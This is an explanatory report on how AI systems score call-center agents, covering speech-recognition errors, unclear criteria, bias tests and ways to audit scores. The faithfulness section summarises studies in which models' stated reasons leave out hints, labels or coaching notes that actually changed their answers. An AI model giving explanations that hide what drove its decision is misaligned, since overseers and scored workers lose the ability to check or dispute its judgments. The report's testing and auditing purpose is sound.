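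Most of these errors do no harm, because a language model can often work out the intended words from context, as a person can. One agent's transcript in the study reads "the fourth access of the account", presumably meaning "full access". Another line from the same call, "okay and the person was on his scam", is harder to repair, and nobody can recover words that the software dropped. A model instructed to guess more freely might correctly read "well found" as "twelve pounds" on the lost-card call, but on other calls it would add disclosures that the agent never made.

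The word error rate counts every word equally, but a scorecard depends heavily on a few of them. Two wrong words in a 2,000-word call are an error rate of 0.1 percent, yet they lowered the agent's score on the lost-card call by 25 points. A company will learn more from the error rate on amounts, dates and the fixed phrases in its own criteria than from the overall rate.

Observe.AI's 11.2 percent is a single rate for all speakers, so it also doesn't show whether some agents lose more points than others because of speech recognition mistakes. The software makes more mistakes on kinds of speech that were rare in the recordings it learned from. These can include regional and foreign accents and speech affected by a stammer or a stroke. Phone lines add to the problem because they carry a narrower range of sound than a good microphone, and a poor connection loses fragments of speech.

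These errors don't average out. If the software handles an agent's accent badly, it will get her words wrong on every call, and scoring more calls will make her low average look more reliable. A company can check for this without asking anyone about their accent or health. It can have people transcribe a few of each agent's calls, calculate the software's word error rate for each agent, and see whether the agents with the highest rates also have the lowest scores.

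Filtering out calls with connection problems reduces scoring errors caused by bad lines, and AWS also supplies an audibility measure that can fill in part of the form. The filter would probably have missed the lost-card call, since the line was poor for only a second or two. Filtering also means that an agent with an unreliable home connection is scored on fewer calls.

Software can also attribute words to the wrong speaker. Observe.AI's scorecards include a criterion on whether the agent read out a customer's date of birth, phone number or similar details before the customer gave them. The same words can be correct or a violation depending on who said them, so if the software swaps the speakers, an agent who only asked for a date of birth appears to have disclosed it. A company may well set the whole score to zero for failing a privacy criterion, and then one wrong label is enough to do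 that. Recording the agent and the customer on separate channels prevents most swaps, but it doesn't help when a relative joins the customer on speakerphone or a supervisor joins the agent.

Translating or summarizing a call adds another step where information can change. AWS's *Amazon Connect Customer expands automated performance evaluations to Malay* (2026) describes software that can score a conversation in Malay and write the evaluation in English. This lets a company use one scorecard everywhere, but a manager who reads only English can't check the evaluation against what the agent said. *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) tested 20 models on summarizing 2,500 real calls and found that all of them systematically gave some aspects of the calls too much or too little attention. The study didn't test scoring, but a scorer working from such a summary couldn't recover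 what it left out, which is a good reason to score the full transcript.

### Facts outside the transcript

Even a perfect transcript leaves out the customer's account, the agent's screen and any earlier contacts. AWS's *Evaluate performance using generative AI (preview)* recommends using AI only for questions that can be answered from the transcript alone, as does Genesys' *Automated scoring options in evaluation forms*.

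Many ordinary criteria depend on records that aren't in the transcript. One of Observe.AI's criteria is whether the agent gathered the information required to investigate the problem. If the customer's address is already on the screen, a competent agent won't ask for it, and in the transcript she looks the same as an agent who forgot. An agent may also skip the identity check because the automated phone menu has already done it. A score based only on the transcript would wrongly fail the agent in both cases.

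A company can make such a question answerable by changing what the criterion measures, but this can lead to false passes. Observe.AI classifies "Did the agent resolve the issue for the customer?" as an objective question. Under its instructions, the agent must provide a resolution by the end of the call and the customer must acknowledge it, for example with "okay" or "thanks". A reviewer can check both in the transcript, but an agent who promises a new card, gets a "thanks" and forgets to order it will pass.

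Amazon's experiment with simulated customers suggests that the better remedy is to give the scorer the relevant records. But connecting it to the company's systems takes work and gives another program access to customers' data. If a company isn't willing to do this, a person with access to the account should answer the question, or the company should drop the question.

### Unclear criteria

AWS also advises against using generative AI for questions with a numeric answer, such as the length of the call, which the phone system can measure exactly. It advises against using it for highly subjective questions too, and gives the example "Was the agent attentive during the call?"

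That advice comes from the preview release, in which a manager clicked a button to get a suggested answer, for up to five questions per contact. AWS now lets the software submit evaluations by itself, so a badly chosen question does more damage than it did when a manager saw every suggestion. AWS's own marketing also makes the advice harder to take seriously. *Amazon Connect Contact Lens now provides generative AI-powered agent performance evaluations (preview)* (2024) announced the feature with the example of whether the agent showed empathy while delivering bad news, which is at least as subjective as attentiveness.

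The rest of the guidance, on wording, is sensible. A criterion should be a full sentence, such as "Did the agent attempt to validate the customer's identity?", and its instructions should list what the agent has to ask for. Managers should put words in quotation marks only if they want those exact words. An agent who wishes the customer a nice afternoon will fail a criterion that quotes "Have a nice day".

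It isn't always obvious which criteria are subjective. Sood, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *What Question Did You Answer?*, had five experts answer 12 scorecard questions, each on about 300 calls, and kept only the calls on which at least four experts agreed. That left 245 calls for whether the agent had used the customer's name three times, but only 160, or 53 percent, for whether the agent had communicated in a natural and engaging way. If the experts had answered by tossing coins, at least four would have agreed about 37.5 percent of the time. The question about disclosing personal details has long and specific instructions, and a reader would probably call it objective, but at least four experts agreed on only 180 calls.

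Scores also go wrong when a question lacks a "not applicable" option. One of the 12 questions is whether the agent refrained from helping the customer. The model is instructed to exclude calls where the customer isn't present, but it can only answer "yes" or "no", and both are wrong for such a call. Twilio, another maker of contact-center software, has managers switch on the "not applicable" option for each question, so forgetting to do this for even one question creates the same problem. Even when the option is available, the scorer may not use it when it should, given how often decision models failed to answer "none" in Dialpad's tests.

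Instructions can also contradict the question. One question asks whether the agent used the customer's name "at least thrice". Its instructions repeat this but then tell the scorer to check for at least two uses. An agent who says the name twice therefore meets the second instruction but fails the question as worded.

### Backward questions

Sood's team at Observe.AI developed a method for finding out how a model has interpreted a criterion. The researchers call it backward questioning, because it starts from the answer. It has five steps:

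1. A small, cheap model answers the criterion for a set of calls that experts have already scored, giving its reasoning each time.
2. A larger model reads the transcript, the reasoning and the answer, and writes questions to which that answer would have been correct.
3. The software discards odd questions and groups the rest by meaning.
4. The larger model sees which groups go with right answers and which with wrong ones, and rewrites the instructions to rule out the misreadings.
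5. The small model tries the new instructions on other calls, and the cycle repeats until its results stop improving.

Suppose the criterion is whether the agent was ready to help, and the small model keeps answering "no" for agents who clearly were. The backward questions might show that the model was actually answering "Did the agent explicitly state that they will look into the customer's issue?" Knowing this helps a manager more than an accuracy figure does, because it shows which sentence in the instructions needs work.

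The new instructions improved the small model's macro F1 on eight of the 12 criteria, left it unchanged on two and lowered it on two. The table shows seven of the criteria. The large model used the original instructions.

| Did the agent ... | Small model | Small model, new instructions | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep the focus on a resolution? | 59.3 | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| indicate readiness to help? | 42.9 | 62.9 | 86.6 |
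| use the customer's name three times? | 59.9 | 65.7 | 67.5 |
| communicate naturally? | 47.9 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| disclose personal details first? | 45.5 | 45.5 | 81.5 |
| acknowledge the issue? | 93.0 | 90.7 | 95.3 |
| ask the customer to repeat something? | 69.3 | 63.3 | 65.7 |

The final test used a quarter of the calls, only 40 to 61 per criterion, so one or two calls could account for a change of a few points. The gains of 20 and 28 points are too large to be explained by one or two calls.

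It is less clear that the backward questions themselves produced the gains. The researchers also tried two existing methods of rewriting instructions automatically. One, PRESTO, raised the average over the 12 criteria from 59.4 to 67.1, while backward questioning raised it to 67.0. Rewriting the instructions evidently helps, and several methods seem to work equally well. Backward questions have the advantage that people can read them, though the study didn't test whether managers find them useful.

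Better instructions also can't make up for a model that is too weak. On disclosing personal details, the small model scored 45.5, about what software would get by answering "no" every time. The large model scored 81.5 with the original instructions, so the small model had plenty of room to improve. Sood and colleagues instead attribute its lack of improvement to the original instructions, which they say were already explicit and left little room for any. A company in this position should use the larger model for that criterion.

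A person needs to read the rewritten instructions before they go live. The instructions for using the customer's name still require only two uses, although the question requires three. The instructions for readiness to help grew from two sentences to a checklist that includes outlining specific steps and committing to an action. The checklist is easier to check, but an agent who says "of course" and fixes the problem on the spot might now fail. It is worth paying for a manager's time to read the result, even though this will cost more than the rewriting, which costs about $2 per criterion.

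### Details that should not matter

Even with an accurate transcript and a clear criterion, a model may react to something irrelevant. Mayilvaghanan's team measured this with 3,000 real calls from 12 industries and 30 scorecard questions, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The researchers made several versions of each call that differed in one detail, and 18 models answered the same question about every version. The flip rate is the share of pairs of versions that received different answers:

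$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs of versions with different answers}}{\text{all pairs of versions}}$$

Suppose a call has six versions, each with an agent's name that suggests a different ethnic group, and the model answers "yes" for five and "no" for one. The six versions form 15 pairs, and the answers differ in five of them, so the flip rate for that call is 33 percent.

The study varied 13 details. Four concerned the agent's identity (gender, ethnicity, religion and disability). Five were background information placed before the transcript, such as past scores, notes from earlier coaching or the customer's importance to the company. The last four concerned style (directness, politeness, formality and emotional language). For ethnicity and religion, the researchers first changed only the name, then also added expressions such as "Inshallah" or "God bless".

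Averaged over all the details, the flip rate ranged from 5.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Newer models have replaced most of the 18 models, so the exact rates matter less than which details had the largest effect. The table gives the average flip rate across all the models for ten of the 13 details.

| What differed between versions | Flip rate |
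|---|---|
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |
| Ethnicity, by name and expressions | 9.7% |
| The customer's status | 9.6% |
| Religion, by name and expressions | 9.2% |
| The agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| Emotional language | 7.9% |
| Directness | 7.6% |
| Formality | 7.1% |
| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Gender | 6.8% |
| Religion, by name only | 6.3% |
| Ethnicity, by name only | 6.0% |
| Nothing (the same version run again) | 3.8% |

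The last row shows how often models change their answers when the input is identical, so part of every flip rate in the other rows is ordinary noise. The size of that part varies by model. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.3 percent of its answers on identical input and 5.4 percent when a detail differed. DeepSeek-R1 changed 9.0 and 10.9 percent, so most of what looks like bias in that model is noise. On average, changing only a name raised the flip rate two or three points above the noise level.

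Coaching notes had by far the largest effect. If a model is first given a note that an agent "needs more empathy", its answers and advice about the next call change. The models also rated each call from 0 to 100, with a higher rating meaning the agent had less to improve, and different notes changed that rating by an average of 25.6 points. An agent who once received a critical note could therefore keep getting the same criticism for calls that don't deserve it.

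The flip rate is limited as a measure of fairness because it ignores direction. A model that fails women but passes men on 3 percent of calls, and does the reverse on another 3 percent, has the same flip rate as one that fails only women, on 6 percent. The rate therefore can't distinguish an unreliable model from one that discriminates. A company testing its scorer should count the flips in each direction, which takes no extra data.

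Some of the changes were also relevant to the agent's performance. In one call, where the customer had reported a scam, the researchers had the agent call the story "a dime a dozen" to signal a white speaker. A human evaluator might well mark an agent down for that. One of the 30 questions is about matching the customer's tone, and its instructions count "overly formal" communication against the agent. When the researchers make an agent more formal and the answer to that question changes, the model may be following its instructions. The researchers checked that the versions kept their meaning, first with another model and then with people, who confirmed at least 98 percent, but a sentence can become ruder without changing its meaning. The results for names, past scores and coaching notes don't have this problem, so they are the most convincing part of the study.

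The team also ran eight of the models on 1,200 artificial calls. Coaching notes again had the largest effect, at 12.3 percent, but past scores had one of the smallest, at 5.5 percent. The ranking of the models also changed. Claude Sonnet 4, the steadiest on real calls, had an average flip rate of 9.8 percent on the artificial ones, slightly worse than Llama 3.2 3B. A vendor's fairness results on other calls are therefore weak evidence of fairness on a company's own calls.

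Telling eight models to ignore such details lowered their flip rate by an average of 2.4 points. The largest drop was 4.2 points, and one model got slightly worse. The instructions also required a "no" if the transcript had no explicit evidence for a "yes". That rule would guarantee a false fail on the lost-card call. It may also account for some of the improvement, since a model that answers "no" more often has fewer answers to flip.

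Withholding the information works better than telling the model to ignore it. Scoring a single call doesn't require the agent's past scores, her coaching notes or the customer's status, so a company can leave them all out. The program that removes personal data can also replace names. If managers want coaching advice based on an agent's history, they can request it separately after the scoring is finished. Expressions and dialect are harder to deal with because they are part of what the agent said.

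### Leniency and displayed empathy

A scorer can be consistently too generous or too strict. The cause is often a rule, stated or not, about how to answer when the transcript doesn't contain enough evidence. Observe.AI's criterion on the customer's experience is marked as a pass unless the customer shows dissatisfaction, while its fairness instructions require a "no" to every question unless there is evidence for a "yes". If a customer says very little, the first rule produces a pass and the second produces a fail.

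Leniency also varies by criterion, as it did in Sprinklr's comparison, so adjusting the total by a fixed number of points won't correct it. A company has to compare the software's pass rate with its evaluators' for each criterion, then rewrite the rule for the silent cases.

Some scorers are lenient because they give agents credit for sounding helpful. A scorer that sees only the transcript has better evidence that the agent was sympathetic than that the customer got the refund or replacement card. Some scorecards add to the problem. Observe.AI's question about the customer's experience explicitly applies whether or not the agent solved the problem, which is fair to an agent who had no way to solve it. But a pleasant agent who fixes nothing can pass if three or four criteria reward manner and only one rewards the result.

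The evidence that this happens comes mainly from Amazon's simulated conversations, where satisfaction ratings didn't predict success. Observe.AI's 7.9 percent flip rate for emotional language shows that such language affects models' judgments, but not that it makes them more favorable. A company can give the result more weight than the agent's manner, and check the scores against records such as whether the customer called again within a week about the same problem. Repeat calls are an imperfect check, because some customers give up and others call back about something the agent couldn't have prevented.

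### Repeated runs and new versions

Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Observe.AI set it to zero for most of its models, which removes most of the randomness but evidently not all. With a 3.8 percent chance of a different answer per criterion, almost a third of ten-criterion scorecards would have at least one different answer on a second run, if the changes are independent. The share would be one in eight for Claude Sonnet 4 and three in five for DeepSeek-R1.

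Running the scorer several times and taking the majority answer reduces this noise, at several times the price, but it doesn't make the answers right. Claude 3.5 Haiku always gave the same answer to identical input, yet its flip rate was 10.6 percent when an irrelevant detail changed. A company also shouldn't treat a second run as a review of a disputed score. Without new information, a second run can reveal that the first answer was uncertain, but it can't confirm that the answer was right.

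Larger shifts come from changes to the model or its instructions. In the backward-questions study, changing the model and changing the instructions each raised macro F1 by more than 25 points on at least one criterion. These changes improved the scoring, but on a dashboard they would look like a sudden change in the agents' behavior, so an agent whose average falls in the week of an update may have done nothing differently.

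Changing the question itself has a similar effect. Twilio warns managers in its documentation not to radically change a question's meaning once they have used it for assessment, because the old answers stay attached to the new wording and make reports confusing. Even a small edit, such as requiring the agent to state a fee "clearly", can make last month's pass rate incomparable with this month's.

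Genesys offers a partial safeguard. According to its German help page *Automatisierte Bewertungsmöglichkeiten in Bewertungsformularen*, the product tracks the AI's accuracy on each question over 25 submitted evaluations. It hides the AI's answers from evaluators if accuracy is too low and shows them again once accuracy is back to at least 75 percent. But 25 evaluations is a small sample, so a scorer that is right only 65 percent of the time would still reach 75 percent in about one batch out of six. Republishing a changed form also erases the accuracy history. That is reasonable, since the old results no longer apply, but it leaves evaluators without a track record for the question when they most need one.

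A stronger safeguard is a fixed set of calls that evaluators have already scored. Before any change goes live, the company runs the old and new versions of the scorer on these calls and compares their answers for each criterion. If the answers differ much, managers can start a new trend line instead of comparing agents across the change. The company needs to know about changes in advance, so its contract should require the vendor to announce model updates. The set also needs new calls periodically, because a scorer that does well on calls about last year's products can do badly when the products change.

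### Emotion in the voice

Some systems try to infer how the agent or customer feels from the sound of their voice. The software measures features such as pitch, loudness and speed, and matches them to emotion labels that people gave to other recordings. It therefore predicts how listeners would describe the voice, which may not be how the speaker felt. EU law largely bans employers from using such systems on their workers.

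The same sound can also have many causes. A customer may speak loudly because he is angry, hard of hearing or standing next to a road. The software may classify an agent with a naturally flat voice as bored on every call. Pitch patterns differ between languages and accents, and phone lines remove part of the sound. A company can adjust for some of this by comparing each agent's voice with her usual voice, but not for causes that nobody recorded.

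There is also no good way to settle a dispute over a score. If software gives an agent 40 out of 100 for warmth, no fact in the recording can prove the score wrong, and another listener can only offer a second opinion.

Leaving out the audio creates the opposite problem. Observe.AI's models had to judge from the transcript alone whether the agent matched the customer's tone, but a sincere "I'm so sorry to hear that" looks the same in a transcript as a sarcastic one. Companies can avoid both problems by scoring behavior that a recording can confirm, such as whether the agent interrupted the customer or left them in silence for a minute without explanation. Such behavior covers less than "empathy" does, but agents can check these scores against the recording and dispute them.

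### Agents who adapt to the scorer

Agents who know what raises their scores will do more of it. Much of this is what the company wants. If agents start stating fees slowly and clearly because the software keeps missing them, customers benefit too. But some behavior raises scores without serving the customer, such as saying "I completely understand how frustrating that must be" on every call, even when the customer isn't frustrated.

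Precise criteria make it easier for agents to score well without meaning what they say. To meet the checklist that improved the scoring of readiness to help, an agent has to say what steps they will take and that they will take them personally. The agent can say this in ten seconds and then do nothing. A criterion that requires exact words is even easier to satisfy insincerely.

Observe.AI's results give a rough idea of how much agents can gain from style alone. Changing how polite an agent was altered 6.9 percent of the answers, compared with 3.8 percent when the input was identical. Most answers evidently depend on something other than politeness, so adding a few thank-yous is unlikely to raise an agent's score much. But the researchers weren't trying to raise scores when they made these changes. Agents who see their results every day can experiment until they find phrases that work, and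 will probably raise their scores more than a random change would.

Hiding the criteria would make this harder, but it would leave agents unable to dispute a score or learn from it, which workers in British call centers complained about. It is better to keep the criteria public and watch for scores that rise while results stay the same. If the average empathy score goes from 70 to 95 in three months but complaints and repeat calls don't change, agents have probably learned the phrases, and the criterion no longer distinguishes good calls from bad ones. The company should then rewrite or remove the criterion, and shouldn't punish agents for doing what the scorecard rewarded.

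### Which failures a reviewer can catch

A reviewer can correct many of these errors by checking each call's recording. Others are visible only when someone compares many calls or scores the same call twice, because each answer looks reasonable on its own. The scorer's explanation is of limited help with either kind, since it may sound convincing without reflecting what produced the answer.

| Failure | Would an explanation reveal it? | Could a reviewer of one call catch it? | What would testing many calls add? |
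|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard words | Sometimes, if the evidence quote is garbled | Yes, with the audio | Shows which accents and lines suffer most |
| Confused speakers | Sometimes, if the quote names the wrong speaker | Yes, with the audio | Shows how often it happens |
| Facts outside the transcript | Rarely | Only with access to the records | Shows which criteria depend on records |
| Vague or contradictory criterion | Often, if it states how the scorer read the question | Partly, since reviewers may disagree too | Shows where evaluators disagree |
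| Missing "not applicable" | Usually | Yes | Shows which criteria need the option |
| Reaction to names, notes or past scores | No | No | Only testing can detect it |
| Leniency or strictness | No | One wrong answer, but not the pattern | Only testing can establish the pattern |
| Credit for empathy without a result | Sometimes | Yes, with access to the records | Shows whether scores track results |
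| Different answers on repeated runs | No | Only by running the scorer again | Shows how often it happens |
| Shift after an update | No | No | Only testing can detect it |
| Emotion inferred from voice | No | No, because the recording can't settle it | Shows whether some groups score lower |
| Agents using phrases that score well | No | Rarely | Shows scores rising without better results |

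## What an explanation of a score shows and whether it can be trusted

The agent on the lost-card call got an explanation for losing 25 points. She can check the stated reason and the cited line against the recording to find the mistake, but she can't tell from them whether that reason led the model to answer "no". People tend to want an explanation to give them both an argument they can check and a true account of how the software reached its answer. Current software is much better at supplying the argument.

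### What a full explanation contains

A full explanation of one answer has six layers. The confidence figure in this table is invented, like the call.

| Layer | On the lost-card call |
|---|---|
| The criterion as worded, with its instructions | "Agent disclosed the fee": yes if she stated the amount before the customer agreed to pay |
| The evidence quote, with speaker and time | Agent, 4:12: "that's well found for the courier" |
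| The reasoning from evidence to answer | She arranged a courier, and no amount appears before the customer agreed |
| The confidence | 0.62 |
| The effect on the total | 25 points lost, so 75 instead of 100, with a pass mark of 80 |
| What would have earned a pass | Stating the amount before the customer agreed |

An agent needs to know how the criterion is worded, how it affected her total and what would have earned a pass before she can decide whether to dispute the score or change how she works. The British call-center workers who couldn't see their criteria lacked this information. Social Europe reports that sentiment scores could change their variable pay by up to 40 percent.

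A reviewer mainly needs the evidence quote with a link to the audio, because they have to decide quickly whether one answer is right. An auditor, who may work in the company's compliance department or come from outside, has to judge the scoring of thousands of calls, so one explanation is of little use. The auditor needs the exact instructions and model behind each score, and test results showing whether the stated reasons are faithful, meaning they reflect what produced the answers.

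A poor explanation of the failed fee criterion might read:

> Fee disclosure: not met. The agent should be more transparent about costs and make sure that customers feel fully informed.

This would fit almost any call. It cites no passage and no rule, so the agent has nothing to dispute. A good explanation might read:

> The call was marked "No" for "Agent disclosed the fee". This took off 25 points, leaving a total of 75 against a pass mark of 80. To pass, the agent must state the amount before the customer agrees to pay. A search of all 31 of the agent's turns found no amount and no mention of a charge, cost or fee. The closest passage is at 4:12: "that's well found for the courier". Speech recognition had low confidence in "well found", so the recording is worth checking. "The courier costs twelve pounds" would have met the criterion. The "No" has a confidence of 0.62.

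The second explanation supports an answer that is just as wrong, but it directs the reader to the two misheard words.

### What products show

When Amazon introduced AI suggestions for scorecards in 2024, it promised managers a justification for each suggested answer, with the points in the transcript that the software had used. Kore.ai, another maker of contact-center software, describes a more detailed display in *AI-Assisted Manual Audit*. For each question, the reviewer sees the result, a dropdown labeled "AI Justification" with the model's reasoning, and a "View Chat" link that opens the relevant part of the transcript and recording.

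In Kore.ai's product, some criteria apply only after a trigger, such as a customer asking about interest rates. If a company turns on trigger scoring, the reviewer sees one justification for whether the trigger occurred and another for whether the agent responded properly. The reviewer can then distinguish an agent who answered badly from one who was never asked, which a single "no" would not show.

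An agent could easily misread the percentages on such a screen. Kore.ai gives "Adhered (70%)" as an example of a result. Its documentation also describes a similarity threshold, above which the agent's response counts as fully meeting the criterion, say 60 percent. If the 70 percent is that similarity score, it does not measure the share of points earned or the probability that the answer is right.

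Dialpad explains its predicted customer-satisfaction ratings under seven headings. Most, such as knowledge and empathy, concern the agent, but one covers friction outside the agent's control, such as a bad transfer or a system outage. When a low rating comes with that heading, a supervisor can see that coaching the agent won't fix the problem.

Companies decide whether agents see any of this. In Kore.ai's product, a setting determines whether agents can view automated scores or only calls that a person has audited.

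### Why the stated reason may not be the real one

A language model generates text in sequence, with each piece depending on everything before it. If a scorer gives its answer before its reason, the reason can't have influenced the answer and is only a plausible justification produced afterward. If the reason comes first, it can influence the answer, but so can everything else in the input, including the agent's name and any coaching notes, and the explanation need not mention those. Observe.AI's scorer was almost as accurate when it stopped listing its evidence.

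In a third arrangement, one model answers and another writes the reason. A company that scores calls with decision models, which write no prose, would need a second model to offer explanations. The second model could only infer why the first answered as it did.

Researchers test for faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. Since only the hint differed, it very probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

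In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer from a supposed expert could sway models whose written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion (recounted in *Lie to Me*, Young 2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so being long and detailed doesn't make an explanation more trustworthy.

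Young extended the test to 12 openly available models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The five kinds that added text changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs that used them. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and had little relation to model size.

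Young also measured acknowledgment a second way, by searching for telltale phrases and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
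| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor's view, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Many models apparently mentioned the professor and then gave an argument that seemed to reach the same answer independently. An explanation can therefore mention an influence without showing how much it mattered. The gap is also large enough that no single percentage from this research should be relied on heavily. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 74.8 percent in Young's study and 39 percent in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

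The hint about an earlier answer is the most relevant to scoring. It resembles a company giving the scorer an agent's past scores or old coaching notes. In Observe.AI's fairness study, coaching notes changed more answers than any other detail. If scorers behave like the models in Young's test, their explanations would be especially unlikely to mention this influence.

Reasoning models usually separate their thinking from the final answer meant for the user. Young's keyword search found the hint in the thinking about 87.5 percent of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A keyword search is crude, and part of the gap may exist because final answers are shorter. Still, the text in a justification panel is probably closer to the final answer than to the thinking.

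The thinking isn't a full record of how a model reached its answer either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early, then kept generating reasoning as if they hadn't.

These experiments all used exam-style questions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) studied a task closer to scoring. Six models read two answers to a factual question, or two short pieces of creative writing, chose the better one and gave a brief reason. The researchers attached an irrelevant label to each text, such as whether its author was educated or whether it dated from 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. On average, the swap changed how often a model chose the first text by 18 percentage points for factual answers and 23 points for creative writing. The labels appeared in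 about 10 percent of the models' reasons for factual answers and 2 percent of those for creative writing.

Many choices didn't depend on a label, so even a perfectly faithful judge wouldn't mention one every time. But swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 points, and its reasons never mentioned a date. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier test of GPT-4o and Gemini, also found that the reasons never mentioned the labels. Conversely, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons on factual questions, although swapping those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points.

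Better models have since replaced all six, and choosing between two stories is more subjective than answering most scorecard questions. The results are strong evidence that fluent reasons can omit a major influence, but we can't infer much from them about how often this happens with current scorers.

An unfaithful explanation can still support a correct answer. If the scorer accurately quotes the agent stating the fee, the agent disclosed it, whatever led the model to its answer. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, make a related argument that a model's reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the underlying computation.

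Faithfulness matters more when someone suspects the scorer of using a factor it shouldn't. In Social Europe's account, developers and managers typically assured the British workers that the software analyzed only the technical content of calls. Many union representatives suspected that tone also counted and that the software might be sensitive to accents. Reading the explanations can't settle that dispute, because the software could penalize an accent without its explanations ever mentioning it.

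### Proving that something was never said

One good quote can prove that the agent disclosed the fee, but proving that she didn't requires a search of everything she said, because she could have disclosed it at any point in the call. The line at 4 minutes 12 seconds shows only where a disclosure would have fitted.

Language models have been much worse at noticing missing text than added text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an average F1 of 71.2 percent. When the researchers inserted foreign lines into poems instead, all three models they tested scored about 99.5 percent. The researchers suggest that this is because models work by attending to relevant text, and a gap contains no text to attend to. Performance improved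 by 35.7 percent on average when a placeholder marked each missing line.

Those models are old, but Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in the checking of medical notes. They made flawed copies of accurate consultation notes, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. Eight versions of an automated judge then scored the notes against the transcripts. The judges rated the flawed copy below the accurate one 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact was added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact was missing, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

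Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among several runs didn't produce a usable detector of omissions. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped, but the more sensitive of the two methods that did this caught only 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and raised false alarms on 6.2 percent of the accurate notes.

A well-written scorecard already lists the items to check. With "Did the agent disclose the fee?", the model looks for one specific thing, the kind of check that worked better, whereas with "Did the agent give the customer all the required information?" it has to work out what might be missing. If the medical results carry over to calls, the broad question will produce false passes, and a company should replace it with one question for each required item.

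The explanation of a "no" should list what the software looked for, which parts of the call it searched, the closest passages it found and any stretches where the transcript is unreliable. Kore.ai's product can help by listing which steps of a required procedure the agent left out and, in one mode, by flagging near misses, where the agent's words came close to the expected response but did not reach the threshold.

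A transcript search can still miss words that speech recognition got wrong or dropped. If the audio is unclear when the agent would have stated the fee, "cannot tell" is a better answer than "no", and the scorer should have that option.

### Tests a company can run

The simplest test is to check that the quotes are real, and ordinary software can do this for every score. It searches the transcript for the exact words, then confirms the time and the speaker. This catches quotes that the model invented and customers' words that it attributed to the agent. It can't show that a quote supports the answer, and it misses errors in the transcript. A mistranscribed quote such as "That's well found for the courier" would pass because those words are in the transcript under the agent's name, so someone has to compare a sample of the quotes with the audio.

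A company can test whether a passage affected the answer by deleting it and scoring the call again. Suppose speech recognition had transcribed the agent correctly and the scorer had passed her, citing her sentence about the twelve pounds. Without that sentence, the "yes" should become a "no". If it doesn't, the model may have relied on something else, or the agent may have mentioned the fee twice. Repetition is common, at least in medical notes. Fox's team found that 32 percent of the facts in their accurate notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44 percent of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

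The tester should therefore delete every mention and check that the conversation still makes sense, then separately delete an unrelated passage of similar length for comparison. Each version should be run several times because models sometimes give different answers to identical input. If the answer changes only when the cited passage is deleted, the passage mattered, but other things may have mattered as well.

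For a "no", the company can add the missing words instead. Replacing "well found" with "twelve pounds" in the transcript of the lost-card call would presumably change the answer to "yes", which would show that the transcript was wrong, not the scoring model.

A company with enough control over the model can also alter its reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and let it continue to an answer. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the altered step. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarizes, did this with Claude models and found that how much the answer depended on the reasoning varied a great deal between tasks. A company therefore can't assume that a result for the fee criterion also holds for the empathy criterion.

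To look for hidden influences, a company can repeat Observe.AI's fairness test, changing the agent's name or adding an old coaching note, and compare the explanations as well as the answers. If the answers change much more often than they do when the same input is rerun, and the explanations don't mention the changed or added detail, the explanations are unfaithful. The test takes hundreds of calls, because a single changed answer may be noise, and it finds only the influences that someone thought to test.

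In the last test, someone who hasn't seen the score reads only the criterion and the evidence quotes, then decides whether the agent met the criterion. If that person can't decide, the agent won't be able to tell from the quotes why she passed or failed. If the person reaches the same answer as the software, the quotes are enough to support that answer, but it may still be wrong, as it was on the lost-card call. A second person should therefore score the same call from the full recording. If the first person agrees with the software and the second doesn't, the quotes are misleading.

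### What agents do with the feedback

Explanations are also supposed to help agents improve. *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized experiment at a large Asian financial company with 265 new employees who phoned people with overdue loans. For a month, each employee got a daily email that quoted the parts of the previous day's calls that contained mistakes, highlighted each mistake and suggested better wording. Either an AI system or an experienced manager produced the feedback. The company also randomized what it told employees about the source, so some who got AI feedback believed it came from a manager, and some who got a manager's feedback believed it came from AI.

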